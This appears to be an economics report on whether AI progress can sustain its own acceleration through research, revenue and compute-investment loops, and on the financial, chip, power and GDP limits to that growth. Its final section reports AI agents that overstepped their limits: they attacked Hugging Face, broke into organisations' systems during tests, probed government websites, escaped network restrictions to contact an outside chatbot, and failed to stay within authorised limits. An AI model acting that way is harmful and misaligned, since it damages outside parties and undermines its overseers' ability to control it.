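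Inference's share of research spending may be changing quickly, as OpenAI's 100-fold shift towards coding inference suggests. But even if the share had reached 30 per cent at OpenAI, one more ECI point would add at most 9 per cent to the company's research effort. That would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if r is 2.1, but not if r is 1.

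## Can revenue from better AI pay for ever larger training?

With a fixed supply of chips, AI's help with research is probably still too weak to keep progress accelerating. But developers keep buying chips, and a better model attracts the money to train its successor. This money loop can add to the research loop, in which AI helps develop better AI.

### Growth paid for out of income

The economist Robert Solow described a similar loop in 1956, for a whole country. People save part of their income, the savings pay for machines, and the machines raise income. With chips in place of machines,

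yearly growth of the chip stock = (revenue spent on chips ÷ value of the chips) − share of chips retired

If a developer always spends the same share of its revenue on chips, the growth of its chip stock depends on the elasticity of revenue to compute. If the elasticity is 0.5, a developer with twice as many chips earns 1.41 times as much. Its revenue per chip falls by 29 per cent, so its purchases expand the stock 29 per cent more slowly, and eventually they only replace the chips it retires. If the elasticity is 1, revenue doubles when the stock does, and the stock's growth rate stays constant. If it is 1.2, revenue rises 2.3-fold with each doubling of the stock, and growth speeds up.

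Economists usually put the elasticity of output with respect to ordinary machines at about a third. Growth in Solow's model therefore fades unless technology improves for reasons outside the model. The elasticity could be much higher for AI, because extra training improves every copy of a model.

Solow's model also fits AI developers badly because it describes a country that doesn't borrow and so can invest only what it saves. A company can spend other people's savings before it has earned anything, so a developer can grow much faster than its own revenue would allow, as long as the money it needs is small compared with the whole economy's savings.

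### When loops that are too weak alone can work together

Better algorithms can also help design better chips, which speed up research on algorithms. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study such links between fields of research, along with an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome diminishing returns, even when no single loop could.

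An invented example with two fields, software and chip technology, shows why. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either field raises its own yearly gain by 0.6 per cent and the other field's by 0.5 per cent. To keep growing at the same rate, a field's yearly gain has to rise by 1 per cent whenever its level does. If only software improves, its yearly gain rises by just 0.6 per cent, so its growth rate falls by 24 per cent each time its level doubles. But if both fields improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 per cent, and growth speeds up.

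The links have to run in both directions. If better chips helped software a lot (0.8) but better software hardly helped chips (0.1), the combined strength would be 0.6 + √(0.8 × 0.1), or about 0.88, and growth in both fields would fade.

In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, growth reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and only 5 per cent of the research in other fields. The result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. However, the simulation starts with software research fully automated, which no developer has reported.

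Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. One reason to expect production to do best is that a second factory can make as many chips as the first, whereas a second discovery is usually harder than the first. But the production loop would also be the slowest to start, because factories take years to build.

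These odds assume that AI already does the research. Forecasters surveyed by METR in August 2025 had to allow for the chance that it wouldn't. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent.

### Three channels in one condition

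For AI development, Cunningham and colleagues add the money loop to their earlier condition for self-sustaining acceleration, r × a × b > 1. In simpler notation, the new condition is

r × a × b + m × (t + d) + r × b × m × q > 1

The new letters have these meanings:

- m is the percentage rise in revenue from 1 per cent more capability.
- t and d are the percentage rises in capability from 1 per cent more training compute and 1 per cent more data.
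- q is the combined weight of experimental compute and inference compute in research effort.

The first term is the research loop, in which more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the second term, revenue pays for training compute and data, which raise capability even if algorithms never improve. In the third, revenue pays for compute for experiments and AI researchers, which leads to better algorithms and therefore more capability and revenue. If capability earned no revenue, m would be zero and only the research loop would remain.

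The condition assumes, as Solow's model does, that 1 per cent more revenue raises yearly purchases of each input by 1 per cent. It also assumes that the number of human researchers is fixed and that the purchases don't affect the price of chips. The assumption about chip prices is reasonable for one company but less so for all companies together.

Revenue in this condition can mean one developer's income or a whole economy's output. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that the loop already operates within companies. They expect the loop through the whole economy to be slower, and they haven't yet estimated the full condition.

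### A rough test using revenue

The following calculations are simple arithmetic, not published estimates. A tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If revenue rises tenfold over those 15 points, the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute is 1. If revenue rises threefold, the elasticity is log 3 ÷ log 10, or about 0.48. If we ignore data, this elasticity equals m × t, the second term of the condition. A value above 1 would be enough for acceleration even without the other two terms.

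Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's estimate that developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best ECI score has risen about 15 points a year, or threefold per 15 points. In August 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures used a higher figure, tenfold per 15 points. Estimates based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues fall on both sides of the threshold.

| Case | Rise in revenue | Rise in best ECI score | Elasticity |
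|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' usual growth | 3-fold | 15 points | 0.48 |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 to September 2026 | about 12-fold | 25 points | 0.64 |
| AI Futures | 10-fold | 15 points | 1.0 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 to first half of 2026 | about 14-fold | 15 points | 1.1 |

The latest revenue figure in the OpenAI row comes from a press report. The Anthropic row uses the company's prospectus, but some of Anthropic's new customers would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google, so the industry's total revenue rose by less than Anthropic's did.

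Adding the other two terms makes the threshold easier to reach. As an example, suppose r is 1, the research loop is 0.31, and compute has a weight of two-thirds in research. The 0.31 assumes that Anthropic's staff are right about their fourfold uplift, and then allows for the compute that research needs. The two-thirds is Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's budget.

| Rise in revenue caused by 15 more ECI points | Research loop | Revenue spent on training | Revenue spent on research compute | Total |
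|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| 3-fold | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.11 |
| 10-fold | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.98 |

In the middle row, each loop is well below 1, but their total is above 1. Someone who looks only at the research loop could therefore conclude too quickly that AI progress can't sustain its own acceleration. However, with an uplift of 2 instead of 4, the research loop falls to 0.15 and the middle row's total falls below 1, to 0.95.

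But the table requires the revenue growth caused by better models, and the historical figures don't measure that. Sales would have grown even if models had stopped improving, because the products were still new to many customers. Suppose revenue triples in a year and would have grown 1.5-fold with the same models. Better models then account for only a twofold rise, and the elasticity falls from 0.48 to 0.30.

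More chips can also increase revenue. A developer that is turning customers away for lack of chips can sell more of its existing model as soon as a new data centre opens. If it releases a better model in the same month, you can't tell from the sales figures how much the data centre and the new model each contributed.

The calculation also leaves out funding from investors. If they provide most of the money, a developer can buy more compute without any rise in revenue. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest replacing revenue with the total budget, from customers and investors, that a capability gain makes available. This budget could rise by more than revenue after an impressive model, or fall after a disappointing one even as sales grow. They would like to know how developers' fundraising terms change as their models improve.

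### Spending before the revenue arrives

Investors pay for chips today because of what they expect AI to do later. *GATE* represents this with a single planner for the whole economy. The planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. AI spending covers chips, chip factories, data centres and research on software and hardware. The planner chooses the spending path that maximises the total value of people's consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

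In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much automation each amount of compute will bring, so it can start building long before AI earns enough to pay for the construction. In Solow's model, by contrast, people save a fixed share of their income whatever they expect.

*GATE* includes *adjustment costs*, which make fast expansion more expensive than slow expansion. Without them, the planner's foresight would lead it to build almost everything at once. A real developer that expands quickly pays more for scarce equipment and electricians, and some of its chips sit idle while it waits for power.

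Suppose expansion costs

purchases + purchases² ÷ existing stock

and a developer owns $100 billion of equipment. Doubling that in one year costs $100 billion for the equipment and another $100 billion in adjustment costs. If the developer instead adds $50 billion in each of two years, the costs are $75 billion and then about $67 billion, because the stock is larger in the second year. Spreading the work out saves about $58 billion. It is worth hurrying only if having the other $50 billion of equipment a year earlier would earn more than that.

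*GATE* also has an optional setting in which the planner is unsure how much compute automation requires and revises its beliefs as results come in. Its creators expect this uncertainty to make investment lower and steadier. In another setting, the planner ignores some of the benefits research has for others, so it invests too little.

The planner is also the model's main weakness for judging real developers, because it can move resources into AI whenever that benefits society. It never has to persuade a lender or compete with a rival, and it cannot go bankrupt. *GATE* can indicate whether a huge build-up would be worthwhile for the economy, but not whether OpenAI could finance its share. High spending today also shows only what managers and investors believe about future returns. Telephone companies in the late 1990s had similar beliefs about fibre-optic cable and built far more than customers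 needed.

### What companies earn and plan to spend

Anthropic's prospectus is the best public evidence that revenue can cover a growing compute bill. By the second quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was about twice its compute spending, though it also had staff and other costs.

Anthropic's compute spending grew 3.8-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate and the company earned nothing, its remaining $131 billion from investors would last until about the start of 2028. If revenue keeps growing as fast as compute spending, Anthropic may need little of that money for compute, but if sales stall, it has less than two years to adjust.

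OpenAI's finances are less certain. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue, the latest month's sales multiplied by 12, at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024, according to Sherwood News. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported on 29 September 2026 that annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion, but OpenAI didn't confirm the figure. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

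Cloud companies bear much of the cost of construction. Tom's Hardware, using figures the Financial Times compiled, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. If the press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year, less than a fifth of the $725 billion. The comparison overstates the gap, because the cloud companies also build for other customers and use the equipment for several years. But they can't recover what they spend unless spending on AI continues to grow.

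Forecasts of spending on AI infrastructure have quickly become outdated. Bruegel (2024), a European economic think tank, reported that the cost of training a leading model had risen from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024, growing almost sixfold a year. It expected hardware for AI infrastructure to cost more than $1 trillion worldwide by the mid-2030s. The four cloud companies plan to spend almost three-quarters of that amount in 2026 alone, although not all of the money is for AI hardware.

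### Chips, power and patience

Money can't immediately buy more chips if the factories to make them don't exist. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, has invested about $150 billion in five years. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's earnings in 2025 alone could have paid for all of TSMC's investment over the previous three years. The chip industry as a whole therefore has the money to expand much faster. But a new factory takes years to build, and TSMC would bear the loss if demand had fallen by the time it opened.

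Data centres also need land, electricity and the consent of the people who live nearby. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said he wants to build a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Epoch AI put the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, so he would have to build slightly more than one Colossus 2 a week. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and of projects worth $85 billion in three years.

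Larger projects also take longer, so investors wait longer for the evidence they want before they pay for the next one. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors would rather pay for a thousandfold expansion in tenfold steps and check the returns after each one.

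The length of each step then limits how fast compute can grow.

| Time to build and assess a tenfold step | Fastest growth in compute |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10-fold a year |
| 18 months | 4.6-fold a year |
| 2 years | 3.2-fold a year |
| 3 years | 2.2-fold a year |

If construction time grows from 18 months to 3 years, compute growth falls by more than half even if every step pays off. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* estimates current growth at about fivefold a year and expects it to slow within about two years.

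### Running out of GDP

If the four cloud companies' capital spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2029 and $40 trillion in 2033. The American economy now produces about $30 trillion a year. These companies also build and borrow abroad, but no source of savings could support such growth for long.

Basil Halperin's forthcoming paper, *Running out of GDP: Straight lines to long timelines*, also argues that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues. The ECI has risen in a nearly straight line while compute grew several-fold a year. If each further step needs ten times the compute and the economy can't pay for it, extending the line is no longer a safe way to forecast progress.

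AI could avoid this limit by making the economy grow faster, but the measured effect so far is small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise their firm's output by 0.8 per cent over the next three. Executives may be slow to notice what their staff do with AI, and current models are far better than those of three years ago. Still, a 0.8 per cent gain in the economy's output over three years could not pay for AI spending that grew by 77 per cent a year, or more than fivefold over the same period.

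Building data centres adds to GDP, which can make AI look more productive than it is. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that American GDP was 0.2 to 0.3 per cent larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if spending on data centres and related equipment had followed its earlier trend. This extra output comes from building and installing the equipment, and would count towards GDP even if the AI turned out to be useless. To pay for later rounds of training, AI has to raise output after the construction is finished.

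### What slower compute growth would do to progress

If compute grows more slowly, the effect on capability depends on whether algorithms keep improving at the same rate. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, algorithms improve threefold a year, and the ECI rises 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute. The ECI then rises by about 17 points a year. If compute growth falls to twofold a year and algorithms still improve threefold, the rise slows to about 12 points a year.

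Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker expect a larger effect in their 2025 paper *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, developers' compute also produces their algorithmic progress, because researchers use it for experiments. Since compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. In the example above, the ECI would then rise by only about 8 points a year.

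They applied the model to OpenAI's projected compute. In one case, an AI system that completes month-long tasks in 80 per cent of attempts arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The result assumes that software alone cannot produce self-sustaining acceleration. If AI researchers can keep finding better algorithms without more chips, the delay would be shorter. The projection is also out of date, since OpenAI planned to spend about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025.

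A slowdown in AI progress could also weaken the cycle in which revenue from better models funds further training. Smaller capability gains bring in less new revenue, and investors who paid for rapid progress may offer less for the next model. But if rivals also slowed down, a leading model would stay valuable for longer, giving its developer more time to recover its cost.

### When safety failures stop the spending

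In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training while revenue was growing quickly. OpenAI found in July that its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, and it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

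OpenAI paused training again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got around network restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI also halted other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved software tools, and said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

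Low returns don't explain these decisions. Bloomberg reported on 29 September, days after the second pause, that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If the report is accurate, OpenAI expected investors to pay much more for the company even though it had stopped training its best models.

A developer loses little capability by pausing briefly. At 15 ECI points a year, a complete two-week halt would reduce gains by about 0.6 points, and OpenAI paused only part of its work in August. A developer can also use the idle training chips to serve customers. Never selling a trained model is much more expensive, because the developer has already paid for the training. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within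 its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI earns no revenue from such a model's extra capability until it can release the model, even if customers would find it useful.
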